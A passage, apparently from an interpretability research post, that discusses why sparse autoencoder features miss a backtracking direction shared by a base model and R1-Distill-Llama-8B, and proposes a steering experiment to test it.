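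Scarce training examples and rotation could explain why the 46 features have no matches, and they could also hide the backtracking direction. The two models' directions have a cosine of 0.74, barely above the usual cut-off of 0.7, so small errors in each dictionary could push a match below the cut-off. The direction is also active across much of the text. Training an SAE for sparsity favours features that are active only occasionally, so the dictionary may split the direction among many entries.

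Both findings could also be literally true, because they concern different layers of the same pair of models. Ward's direction works best around layer 10, while the 46 features come from layer 19. Reasoning training might add a step between those layers that turns an old signal into a new feature for doubt. Hu's hesitation features perform a roughly similar step in a different model, using mostly existing information to make "wait" more likely.

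A simple experiment would show whether the old dictionary is still useful for backtracking. Researchers could approximate Ward's base-model direction with features from a *Llama Scope* dictionary at the same layer, then steer R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the approximation. If a handful of features worked, the dictionary would already describe the direction in a usable form. If it took hundreds, the base model would have the direction, but its dictionary would be little help in finding or explaining it.
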